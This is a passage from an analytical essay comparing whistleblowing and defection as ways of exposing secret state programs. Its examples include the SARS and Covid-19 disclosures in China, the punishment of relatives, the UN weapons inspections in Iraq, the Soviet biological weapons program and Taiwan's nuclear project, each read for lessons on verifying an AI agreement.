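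On 20 April the leadership removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing from their Party posts, and officials raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339. Jiang's superiors told him not to speak to the press without permission, but the state did not prosecute him. His disclosure had embarrassed the health ministry and the city government, and the national leaders could present themselves as having put things right.

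In February 2004, Jiang wrote to those leaders and asked them to admit that the army had been wrong to kill protesters in 1989, when he had treated some of the wounded. That June the authorities detained him and his wife, and they held him for about seven weeks. He had taken this complaint to the country's own leaders, as a loyal petitioner is supposed to do, but they did not want to hear about 1989. He had been freer to tell an American magazine about an epidemic. His letter soon reached foreign newspapers too, so the leak may have contributed to his detention.

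### Li Wenliang and the doctor who won a medal

After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national health authorities. On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, told her hospital about several patients with an unusual pneumonia, and the hospital informed the district's disease control centre. Hubei province gave her an award in February 2020.

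Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at another Wuhan hospital, had warned former classmates in a private WeChat group on 30 December. He wrote that seven people from a seafood market had SARS. The disease was actually Covid-19, which is caused by a close relative of the SARS virus. He asked the group not to pass the message on, but someone did. His hospital questioned him, and on 3 January police made him sign a letter admonishing him for untrue statements that had disturbed public order. He caught Covid-19 at work and died on 7 February.

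Zhang and Li warned of the same disease in the same city in the same week, but Li went outside the official channel. That was enough to bring in the police while the local authorities still wanted silence, even though he had not accused anyone or approached a journalist.

After Li's death caused widespread public anger, the National Supervisory Commission sent investigators to Wuhan. They concluded that the police had acted improperly. The police withdrew the letter and apologised to his family, and in April the government honoured him as a martyr. The investigators also stressed that Li was a Party member and warned against portraying him as an opponent of the system. As with Jiang, the leadership could accept the disclosure once it had blamed local officials for the cover-up.

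### The same offence in American law

Many people who disclose secrets in the United States go to prison too. The Espionage Act of 1917 punishes unauthorised disclosure of national defence information with up to ten years for each charge, and judges do not let defendants argue that the public benefited. Daniel Hale, a former air force analyst, received 45 months in 2021 for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes. The statutory maximum for disclosing secrets to a domestic newspaper is higher in the United States than under Article 398 in China.

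The official channels differ more. Under a 1998 law, American intelligence staff can report serious wrongdoing that involves classified information to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, and through that office to Congress's intelligence committees. Later rules forbid retaliation, including revoking a security clearance, though staff generally have to appeal within the executive branch rather than in court. In 2019 an intelligence officer used this channel to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. Trump's officials at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed, and it led to Trump's impeachment. Trump later dismissed the inspector general.

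| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Official recipient of complaints about secret wrongdoing | Bodies under Party leadership | Inspectors general and committees of Congress |
| Can the leader's political opponents receive the complaint? | No | Yes, through Congress |
| Usual maximum for unauthorised disclosure at home | 3 years, or 7 if especially serious | 10 years for each charge |
| Maximum for giving secrets to a foreign state | Death | Death, in limited cases |
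| Can defendants argue that the public benefited? | No | No |

President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide a violation of the law. China's State Secrets Law has no such ban, only a requirement to publish information that other laws require to be public. The American ban would give limited help to an engineer who knew about a covert AI program, because officials could say they had classified the program to protect its technology.

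## Punishment of relatives

An engineer who takes secrets out of China escapes punishment under Article 111 once she reaches a country that will not send her back, but her parents and brother in China are still within the government's reach. A government that punishes relatives can still put pressure on people it can no longer arrest. It can also silence insiders who have already decided to risk prison themselves.

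### Why the threat works differently

Someone willing to risk punishment cannot accept that risk on a relative's behalf. Ellsberg was ready to spend his life in prison, but he might have decided differently if the government had threatened to imprison his children. Threatening relatives also gives them a reason to interfere. A husband who will lose his job if his wife talks may try to dissuade her, or report her first.

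Flight can make matters worse. Let V be the value an insider places on exposing a program, S her own punishment, F her relatives' punishment, and q the chance that the government identifies her. If she cares about her relatives as much as herself, she will report from home only if

V > q(S + F)

In an invented example, an official values reporting wrongdoing at 5, rates the harm of her own punishment at 10 and that of her relatives' punishment at another 10, and has a 40% chance of being identified if she reports anonymously. If the government threatens only her, the expected harm is 4 and she reports. If it also threatens her relatives, the expected harm is 8 and she stays silent. If she flees before reporting, she escapes punishment, but her absence identifies her. Her relatives' punishment becomes almost certain, and the expected harm rises to about 10, which is more than if she had stayed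 at her desk and reported anonymously.

### Soviet and North Korean practice

A Soviet decree of 8 June 1934, printed in the Central Executive Committee of the USSR's *Counter-Revolution and High Treason* (1934), treated flight abroad as treason, usually punishable by death. If a serviceman fled, adult relatives who had helped him, or had known and not informed the authorities, faced five to ten years in prison and lost all their property. Other adults who had lived with him or depended on him lost the vote and faced five years' exile in the remotest parts of Siberia.

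The threat of punishing relatives deters only people who know about it. A Soviet text reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *For the Fatherland* explained the penalty to readers. The clause that set this penalty did not cover the families of civilian scientists, but in 1937 a secret police order sent the wives of many convicted "traitors" to camps.

According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, the law on treason changed greatly in 1957–58, and the penalty for relatives disappeared. *Sentenced for “Betraying the Motherland”, 1968* (1968), in the underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, recorded that fleeing or refusing to return was still treason, normally punishable by 10 to 15 years. Even without a special law, the state could still stop relatives from leaving. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, escaped in 1985, but the authorities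 did not let his wife and daughters join him until 1991.

A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that North Korea had sent up to three generations of a family to prison camps for one member's supposed political offence. Kang Chol-hwan entered the Yodok camp in 1977, aged nine, because the authorities had accused his grandfather of treason. Families of people who leave the country to find food or work more often face interrogation, surveillance or banishment to a remote district than imprisonment in a camp. Diplomats usually have to leave a child in the country when they are posted abroad.

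### Chinese pressure on relatives

China has no published law like the Soviet decree, but its officials often threaten people in China who are close to a target abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* calls this "coercion by proxy". The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries whom Beijing had targeted. Half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression*. Because the journalists chose people who were already targets, the proportion among all Chinese critics abroad may be much lower.

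The authorities in Xinjiang have detained relatives of Uyghur journalists at Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. In early 2018, after Gulchehra Hoja reported on the mass detention of Uyghurs, they detained about two dozen of her relatives. They had earlier imprisoned a brother of her colleague Shohret Hoshur and detained two of his other brothers. Both journalists kept reporting after their relatives were detained.

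Governments can use exit bans to hold relatives hostage without jailing them. In 2018 China stopped Victor and Cynthia Liu, two young Americans, from leaving after a family visit. Officials wanted their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud, to return from abroad. He did not, and China let them go in 2021. In Hong Kong, a court sentenced the father of Anna Kwok, an activist in exile, to eight months in prison in February 2026 after he tried to cash in an insurance policy he had bought for her education.

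Nobody has a reliable count of such cases. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026) uses figures collected by the American organisation Freedom House. It records 126 incidents in 2025, and 1,375 since 2014, in which governments used direct physical means such as assault, detention and deportation against critics abroad. China was responsible for more than any other state. The figures leave out threats to families, which NewEurasia's *‘Escalating efforts’* notes are harder to track and confirm.

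### Iraq and Resolution 1441

In November 2002 the UN Security Council tried to protect Iraqi weapons scientists and their families from Saddam Hussein. Resolution 1441 let inspectors interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees' families to travel (CBS News, *Text Of U.N. Iraq Resolution*). The inspectors came from UNMOVIC, a UN commission looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was looking for nuclear weapons.

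The inspectors were never ready to offer scientists interviews abroad, so the fact that none went does not show that they all refused. In late December, the IAEA (2002) was still considering families' consent, protection and possible asylum. The following month, TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that UNMOVIC would soon start inviting scientists to Cyprus. Cyprus refused to grant them asylum, although the United States and Britain had offered to take them. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said that he would not abduct anyone and that "we're not serving as a defection agency". *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) reported that Iraq had meanwhile effectively ruled out such trips.

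On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that he still intended to request interviews abroad "shortly" (statement published with Blix (2003), *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*). The Iraq Inquiry later found that the IAEA had settled its own arrangements before inspections stopped. But the inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

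The figures for private interviews inside Iraq are better. The table combines UNMOVIC's counts from UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), the IAEA (2003), Blix's statement, and Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

| Date in 2003 | People asked so far | Private interviews so far |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
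| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 |

Seven of the first ten acceptances came in the week before 7 March. By then an American army was gathering on Iraq's border, and Blix thought the Iraqi side had been encouraging people not to ask for an official or a tape recorder. The scientists probably accepted because they believed their government now wanted them to, not because they had become braver in a week, so the figures may reflect government permission more than the scientists' own willingness.

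Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003) reports opposite explanations from the two governments. An Iraqi official said the scientists were refusing despite Baghdad's urging. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said Saddam had ordered that any scientist who cooperated be killed along with his family. Both men had obvious motives for their claims. A defector told ABC News that officials had threatened to target the families of scientists who left to meet inspectors, but his account was unconfirmed. Another scientist, quoted in Dawn's *Inspectors acting like mafia*, vowed never to leave Iraq even if his government instructed him to. He may have meant it, but he could hardly have said anything else in public. Iraqi scientists also knew that the regime had killed Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, when he returned home after defecting.

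Blix gave a more practical explanation to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the British investigation into the war. He said many witnesses wanted an Iraqi official in the room because the official could confirm afterwards that they had revealed nothing. Blix had never expected much from interviews abroad either. Even if a scientist could bring ten family members, he said, there would still be "someone against whom reprisals could have been taken".

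The scientists also had much less to reveal than Washington supposed. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. Frightened scientists would have refused private interviews whether or not they had secrets, so refusals were poor evidence of hidden weapons. Yet the White House cited the lack of private access to witnesses as part of its case that Iraq was not disarming. An AI agreement could run into the same problem if one side took threatened engineers' silence as a sign of guilt.

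After the regime fell, Blix told the Council that knowledgeable witnesses "should no longer be inhibited", according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). American forces could by then question the scientists, but found no stockpiles.

Interviews under pressure could still be useful. The IAEA interviewed 17 people, and only two agreed to speak in private without a recording, but the agency said most of the interviews greatly helped it understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities. An engineer who will not accuse her government may be willing to answer technical questions, and inspectors can check those answers.

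### Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in June 2009 on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia while his wife and young son were in Iran. A year later he appeared in online videos, saying in one that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped and tortured him, and in another that he was free and studying in the United States. In July 2010 he went to the office that represents Iran in Washington and asked to go home. Officials and his family gave him a public welcome in Tehran.

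American officials said that he had defected willingly and supplied useful information, and that the CIA had set aside about $5 million for him. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said he had come freely and was free to leave. An email sent shortly before he left, and later released from her account, says "our friend has to be given a way out". It does not name him, but it is more consistent with a defector who had second thoughts than with a prisoner.

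Iran at first treated him as a kidnap victim who had resisted his captors. It then imprisoned him, and announced in August 2016 that it had hanged him for giving vital secrets to the enemy. Iran eventually agreed with the United States that he had passed on information, although a secret trial is weak evidence that he did.

Neither account establishes why he went back. Unnamed American officials told reporters that Iran had threatened his son, but Amiri never confirmed this, and he may have returned because he missed his family. Either way, other Iranian scientists could see that a man who had escaped without his wife and child had come home to them and been executed despite the welcome he received.

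### Testing whether the threat works

The people whom such threats silence never appear in the evidence. Suppose 20 insiders would report a program if they risked only their own punishment, but threats to relatives stop 16 of them. A researcher who interviewed the four who reported would find that all of them had defied the threats, and might conclude that such threats do not work. Gulchehra Hoja, Shohret Hoshur and many of the 105 exiles are like those four.

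The 16 greatly affect the chance of exposure. In the earlier example of a secret project with 287 staff, an 80% fall in willingness to report, from one person in 200 to one in 1,000, would reduce the chance of a report from 76% to 25%.

Cases in which the danger to relatives changed give better evidence of whether it keeps people quiet. For *Transnational Repression, Diaspora Mobilization, and the Case of the Arab Spring* (2016), the sociologist Dana Moss interviewed Libyan and Syrian activists in the United States and Britain. Before the uprisings of 2011, fear for relatives at home had kept many of them quiet. Some spoke publicly once their relatives had fled or were under attack from the regime anyway. This suggests that the threat had silenced them, though the uprisings also gave people new hope that speaking out would achieve something.

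A similar comparison might be possible for insiders. If threats to relatives silence people, those who report should be more likely than their silent colleagues to have no close family in the country, or to have moved their family abroad first. Testing this would require information about the families of both groups, which is hard to get because the governments that make such threats do not publish personnel files.

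### Pressure on relatives in democracies

Prosecutors in democracies sometimes use a suspect's concern for his family. In 1994 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow, pleaded guilty and accepted a life sentence, partly to get his wife a shorter sentence. Unlike relatives who were punished under the Soviet decree despite knowing nothing, she had known about his spying and went to prison for her own offence.

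In 2013 British police held David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, at Heathrow airport for nearly nine hours. Greenwald had published secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor. Miranda was carrying encrypted files from the leak, so the police had a reason to stop him besides the relationship. An appeal court later ruled that the stop was lawful but that the law allowing it gave journalists too little protection.

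Israel comes closer to the Soviet principle in its response to armed attacks. Its army demolishes the family homes of Palestinians who have attacked Israelis, even when it does not accuse the relatives who live there of any crime. No established democracy appears to punish innocent relatives for an insider's disclosure, though relatives can still suffer if the insider loses a salary or goes to prison.

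### What family asylum would have to include

Several AI proposals include asylum for whistleblowers' families, but if an offer covers only a spouse and children, the government can still punish other relatives. The offer would have to cover anyone the government might use as a hostage, including parents, siblings and perhaps in-laws. At ten relatives each, 287 employees would have 2,870 relatives. Every adult would also have to agree to go, and an elderly parent might refuse. If eight of ten relatives left, the government could punish the other two more harshly.

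Timing is just as difficult, because relatives have to leave before the government learns of the report, yet a whole family's sudden departure may give the insider away. The CIA managed this for the Taiwanese nuclear engineer Chang Hsien-yi, but it was moving one household out of a friendly country. China can stop relatives at the airport and already restricts travel by people who handle state secrets. A treaty could forbid exit bans, but inspectors would discover a breach only when someone failed to arrive.

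The countries that promised asylum would also have to honour that promise for decades. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe how American authorities in 2025 detained Guan Heng, who had filmed detention centres in Xinjiang, and deported a Russian dissident and a Russian army deserter, both of whom Russia promptly arrested. Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China although other countries had offered to take them. Before she spoke, an engineer would want her family to have permanent residence that a later government could not easily withdraw.

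Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, would have accepted a promise of safe return for Iraqi scientists instead of asylum. But only Iraq could have kept that promise. A treaty could let inspectors meet regularly with relatives who stayed behind, and could treat a disappearance as a violation. The inspectors would need a list of those relatives, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

It might be safer if informants did not need to flee. Inspectors in Iraq asked for particular scientists, so anyone who agreed to talk in private immediately attracted suspicion. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees attend private meetings of equal length, which would protect an informant much as having an official in the room protected Iraqi witnesses. The plan would not help if the government responded to a leak by punishing the families of everyone who knew the secret.

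## Defectors and the secret weapons programs of closed states

Some insiders have left closed states despite the danger to their relatives, and a few of them exposed secret weapons programs. Those who think insiders will report everywhere can therefore argue that defection replaces whistleblowing where whistleblowing is impossible. The Soviet biological weapons program is a demanding test of this argument because it had tens of thousands of staff and violated a treaty for more than a decade before the first known case of one of its scientists telling a foreign government about it.

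### The Soviet biological weapons program

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the program to a secret decree of 1928. For four decades its scientists worked on natural diseases, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the late 1960s it was making little progress, and some officials thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the program, argued for a much larger one based on genetic engineering. Ovchinnikov may have cared more about money for Soviet biology than about weapons. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but one weapon would get full support.

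A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 ordered the expansion of the country's biological weapons program and the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug business. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons and took effect in March 1975. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a program of five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. Biopreparat alone employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people.

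Western governments had reasons for suspicion. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, later wrote that the military had refused to give up its biological weapons. However, he had not worked on them himself. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise.

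Vladimir Pasechnik could tell them much more, because he directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. While visiting France in 1989, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris, reportedly after the Canadian embassy had sent him away. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him for several years. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) and the University of Maryland (2013) date his defection to late October, but Zilinskas puts it in March.

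### How unlikely the silence was

The convention took effect 14 years and seven months before October 1989. Suppose that 30,000 people worked in the program and that each had a one in 2,000 chance of reporting it during that time. The formula for at least one report then gives about 15 expected reports and about a one in three million chance of none. Even if each person's chance were one in 20,000, the chance of at least one report would be 78%. It would fall to 50% if each person's chance were about one in 43,000.

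These figures, which make the silence look almost impossible, assume that all 30,000 people knew what they were doing. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not. The state gave every secret activity a "legend", a cover story that explained it as peaceful or defensive. An outsider who discovered work on a dangerous virus would be told that it was for a vaccine. The Soviet Union also had a real program of defence against biological attack, which Biopreparat used as a legend for the offensive one. A technician growing bacteria could easily believe the story, because defensive research needs bacteria too.

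If only 300 people (an invented figure) understood the whole purpose, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls to 14%, and the years of silence would not be surprising.

Many of those who did understand thought the United States was breaking the treaty too, which gave them little reason to expose only their own side. President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his colleague Milton Leitenberg interviewed had all had to attend KGB briefings where they were told it continued. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Others may have believed them, or may have found it comforting to say so afterwards. Soviet officials apparently increased production of anthrax weapons because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details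 Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed in the secret American program until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that they had long been out of use. He left for the United States the following autumn. Visits like his could also help an AI agreement, since officials would find it harder to tell engineers that the rival was cheating if some of those engineers had seen its data centers. But visits don't persuade everyone. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured an American weapons laboratory that was about to become a cancer research center, and he complained that the tour was superficial.

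Those who wanted to report also had almost no way to do it. People with access to secrets seldom travelled abroad, and the convention had no inspectors they could write to. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. To report what he knew, Pasechnik needed a trip to the West and an embassy that would believe him.

The formula therefore failed for reasons anticipated in Portnoy's conditions. The state reduced how many people knew, how many objected and how many could get a message out, across the whole program at once. Adding another 10,000 technicians who thought they were making vaccines would barely have raised the chance of exposure.

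### What Pasechnik's report achieved

Britain told the United States what Pasechnik had said, but neither government told the public. President Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta that December. Hoffman notes that the two men had other urgent business, including the future of Germany. The British and American ambassadors first protested in May 1990, more than six months after the defection, and did so privately.

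Soviet officials had expected questions since Pasechnik disappeared. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West a little more about the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. The documents Hoffman published also show that officials misled one another. When Gorbachev asked about the program after the ambassadors' protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent him a highly selective account. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons.

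British and American experts first visited in January 1991, about fifteen months after Pasechnik defected, which left plenty of time to hide evidence. They came away more suspicious. The program officially ended only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention, which the Soviet Union had signed twenty years earlier. The British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993, in an article in The Spectator.

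Even Pasechnik's report came late in the program's life. Zilinskas says Gorbachev had already approved a secret decree in 1987 that gradually scaled the program back, so its fastest growth was over. Two governments learned from Pasechnik what had happened and gained grounds to demand visits, but his defection did not make Moscow comply.

Yeltsin had already admitted that the program existed when Alibek defected. But Alibek had run one of its largest factories and helped manage the whole network, so he could describe how its parts fitted together. Other specialists have doubted some of his later claims, including one about combining smallpox with Ebola, but could not check them against Russian records, which remain closed.

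### Vil Mirzayanov and the Moscow newspapers

Vil Mirzayanov exposed Russian weapons work without leaving the country. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that had been developing Novichok, a family of powerful nerve agents, since the early 1970s. In October 1991, two months after a failed coup had broken the Communist Party's power, he described the work in the Moscow newspaper *Kuranty*, but few people noticed. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published in *Moscow News* a longer article that accused the military of developing new chemical weapons while Russia was negotiating a worldwide ban on them.

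The security service arrested both men that October but soon released Fyodorov. Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov with disclosing state secrets and tried him behind closed doors. They dropped the case in March 1994 after scientists in Russia and abroad protested. Mirzayanov later moved to the United States, but he had already told Russians what he knew.

Pasechnik and Mirzayanov were both senior Soviet weapons scientists, and they spoke out only two years apart, so a change in national culture can hardly explain why Pasechnik needed an embassy and Mirzayanov could use a newspaper. By late 1991 Russia had newspapers that would print such an article, and by 1994 public criticism could discourage prosecutors. This suggests that liberalization changes how people report wrongdoing, and perhaps makes them more likely to report it. But two cases are weak evidence, and the men exposed different kinds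 of weapons programs. Moscow had admitted in 1987 that it possessed chemical weapons, while it still denied having biological ones. The worldwide ban on chemical weapons was not yet open for signature, so Mirzayanov was exposing his government's bad faith, not a breach of that treaty.

Liberalization also left much of the biological program secret. Several Biopreparat scientists who stayed in Russia wrote or spoke about their work after 1991, although they could still be imprisoned for revealing secrets from before 1992. Twenty-five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, Zilinskas found that none of the military officers and officials who ran the program had done so, except to deny that it existed or was offensive. A freer press evidently has less effect on people who remain inside a military organization.

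### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's bomb

The CIA approached Chang Hsien-yi, who later became deputy director of the institute that ran Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons project. Taiwan's authoritarian government had begun the project in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test. Chang told Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, that an American first invited him to lunch in 1969 or 1970, while he was training at a laboratory in Tennessee, but he refused. He agreed to talk in 1980, passed a thorough lie-detector test, and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer called "Mark" in safe houses around Taipei, answered questions about the institute's projects and handed over photographs of documents.

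American officials had suspected the program for years. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was keeping a weapon option "clearly in mind" (Taipei Times, 1999). In 1976 Taiwan promised not to separate plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel. But *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents that it kept looking for ways around American pressure. Chang says the Americans already had the evidence by 1988 and only needed him to corroborate it. David Albright, who wrote a history of the program, thinks Chang was more important than that, because he gave Washington proof that Taiwan could not deny.

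According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), American officials also thought his information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him, and a prosecution would have embarrassed both governments.

Chang therefore had to leave before Washington used what he knew. Military officials needed permission to go abroad, but his family did not attract attention. On 8 January 1988 his wife, Betty, took their three young children to Japan to see Tokyo Disneyland. She thought he might take a job in the United States and that the trip was a test of how easily she could travel and how much she could pack. He flew to the United States the next day on a fake passport from the CIA. In Tokyo a stranger handed Betty a letter from Chang telling her that she would never go back to Taiwan. She told the BBC in *The man who helped prevent a nuclear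 crisis* that she cried. She then flew with the children to meet him in Seattle.

The plan worked partly because she did not know about it, and so could not give it away or behave like someone leaving for good. It also meant she never chose exile. Chang says his only regret is that his parents died before he could see them again.

Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his reformist successor to end the program. By late March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down its largest civilian reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American specialists helped dismantle equipment and remove nuclear material. The BBC reports that Taiwan had been one or two years from completing a bomb.

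This was the most successful defection of the group, but Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and protection and could hardly refuse its demands. The Soviet Union received similar evidence about a bigger program and went on denying it. China or the United States could do the same in a dispute over AI.

Taiwanese opinion of Chang remains divided. The arrest warrant for him expired in 2000, but he has never returned, partly because he fears criticism and its effect on his family there. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from a party that officially opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that his betrayal "cannot be forgiven". Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies, called him a traitor because the weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Su Tzu-yun, a defence researcher, said that precise conventional missiles could now serve much of the bombs' purpose. According to Taipei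 Times (2017), Chang says he acted for Taiwan's people and feared that "ambitious politicians" might use the weapons. These are only a few individuals' views, but they suggest that Taiwan's change to democracy did not settle whether he was right to tell a foreign power.

### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, knew more about Iraq's weapons than almost anyone because he had run the ministry that made them. In August 1995, after a feud within the ruling family, he fled to Jordan with his wife, his brother and his brother's wife, who was also Saddam's daughter.

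By then UN inspectors had spent four years looking for weapons that Iraq had agreed to give up after the 1991 Gulf War. They had traced imports of far more bacterial growth nutrients than Iraqi hospitals could need, and in July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It still denied having put them into weapons. Kamel's flight led Iraq to abandon that denial before the inspectors had questioned him. Iraqi officials blamed him for hiding the truth and led the inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had tried to build a nuclear weapon quickly.

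When the inspectors interviewed Kamel in Jordan, he also told them that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. In August 2002 the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, cited Kamel's case as a reminder that defectors had often revealed more than inspections, but he left out this statement. The interview became public only in early 2003, weeks before the invasion. American investigators later found that Kamel had been broadly right about the stockpiles.

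Kamel accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq in February 1996. He died within days, when members of his own clan attacked the house where he was staying.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked as a chemical engineer on truck-mounted laboratories that could make biological weapons and move before inspectors arrived. The Germans passed his reports to Washington but did not let the Americans question him freely. Only one American official is known to have met him before the Iraq War.

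In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. He relied heavily on the story of an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. He also cited three other sources, including an Iraqi major whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, later said he had warned his superiors about Curveball, but they denied receiving the warning.

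Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the site where Curveball said he had worked. Within a few hours they found that a solid wall blocked the route his trucks would have taken, and their samples showed no trace of biological agents. The invasion went ahead in March. American investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had invented the story to bring down Saddam.

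The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. His lie supplied some of the most vivid evidence in the public case for it, though the American government also had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. Another unreliable exile, Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who left Iraq in 1994, exaggerated his own role and described active weapons programs that did not exist. Amir al-Saadi, the scientist who dealt with the inspectors on Saddam's behalf, truthfully insisted that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but American officials called him a liar.

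A simple calculation shows how an eager audience makes defectors less informative. Suppose a secret program is as likely to exist as not. If it exists, there is a 20% chance that a genuine defector will describe it. Whether or not it exists, there is a 10% chance that someone will invent such a story. Hearing at least one story then raises the probability of a program from 50% to 74%. If the promise of asylum, money or a change of regime raises the chance of an invented story to 30%, hearing one raises the probability only to 59%. (All these figures are invented.)

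### Defection compared with a formal channel

The delays before these insiders spoke varied widely. The delay is counted from the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in the Soviet biological case, and from the 1991 ceasefire terms in the Iraqi case. In the other two cases, it is counted from the approximate start of the work, because no single treaty date fits both.

| Program | Years before the insider told outsiders | Further years before the public knew |
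|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Pasechnik) | 17 | 2–3 |
| Taiwanese nuclear weapons (Chang) | 18 | 4 |
| Russian nerve agents (Mirzayanov) | About 20 | 0 |
| Iraqi biological weapons (Kamel) | 4 | 0 |

The table includes only programs that somebody exposed, so it probably understates how long such secrets last. Even the shortest delay would be too long for an agreement on AI if a state could train and copy a forbidden model within months.

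Chance accounts for much of the variation. Pasechnik happened to travel to France, Chang had studied in Tennessee, where the CIA could approach him, and Kamel quarrelled with his wife's family. These circumstances were unrelated to how serious the violations were. A state that forbade its weapons scientists to travel or study abroad, and had no such quarrels, might never have had a defector.

Defectors also depend on a foreign government to use what they say. The United States had a source inside Taiwan's program for four years before it acted openly. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's report from the other members of the convention while they dealt with Moscow in private. They may have had good reasons, but the other members could not judge the evidence or add to the pressure on Moscow. A rival can publicize only the part of a defector's account that suits it, as Cheney did with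 Kamel's.

A formal channel could have exposed Curveball's dishonesty sooner. UN inspectors already had the right to enter Iraqi sites, so they could test a claim in an afternoon and could use Kamel's defection to demand documents within days. The governments that heard Pasechnik's account had no such right and needed about eight months after their first protest to get experts into Soviet sites. An international body with access to sites can also compare what several insiders say without depending on one intelligence service to share its source.

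The UN inspectors had access to Iraq, but most of the scientists they asked there refused to talk in private. A few people who had escaped supplied leads, but defection did not otherwise replace whistleblowing. An AI agreement could make better use of defectors if it let them report to its inspectors as well as to the government that granted them asylum, and if the inspectors could visit the place they described before anyone had time to empty it.

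## Mordechai Vanunu and a democracy's response

Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, left Israel as an ordinary traveller in January 1986, carrying photographs he had taken inside the country's secret nuclear weapons plant. A British newspaper published them that autumn. Israel had competitive elections and independent courts, so his case is a test of how an open society treats a citizen who exposes a secret nuclear weapons program.

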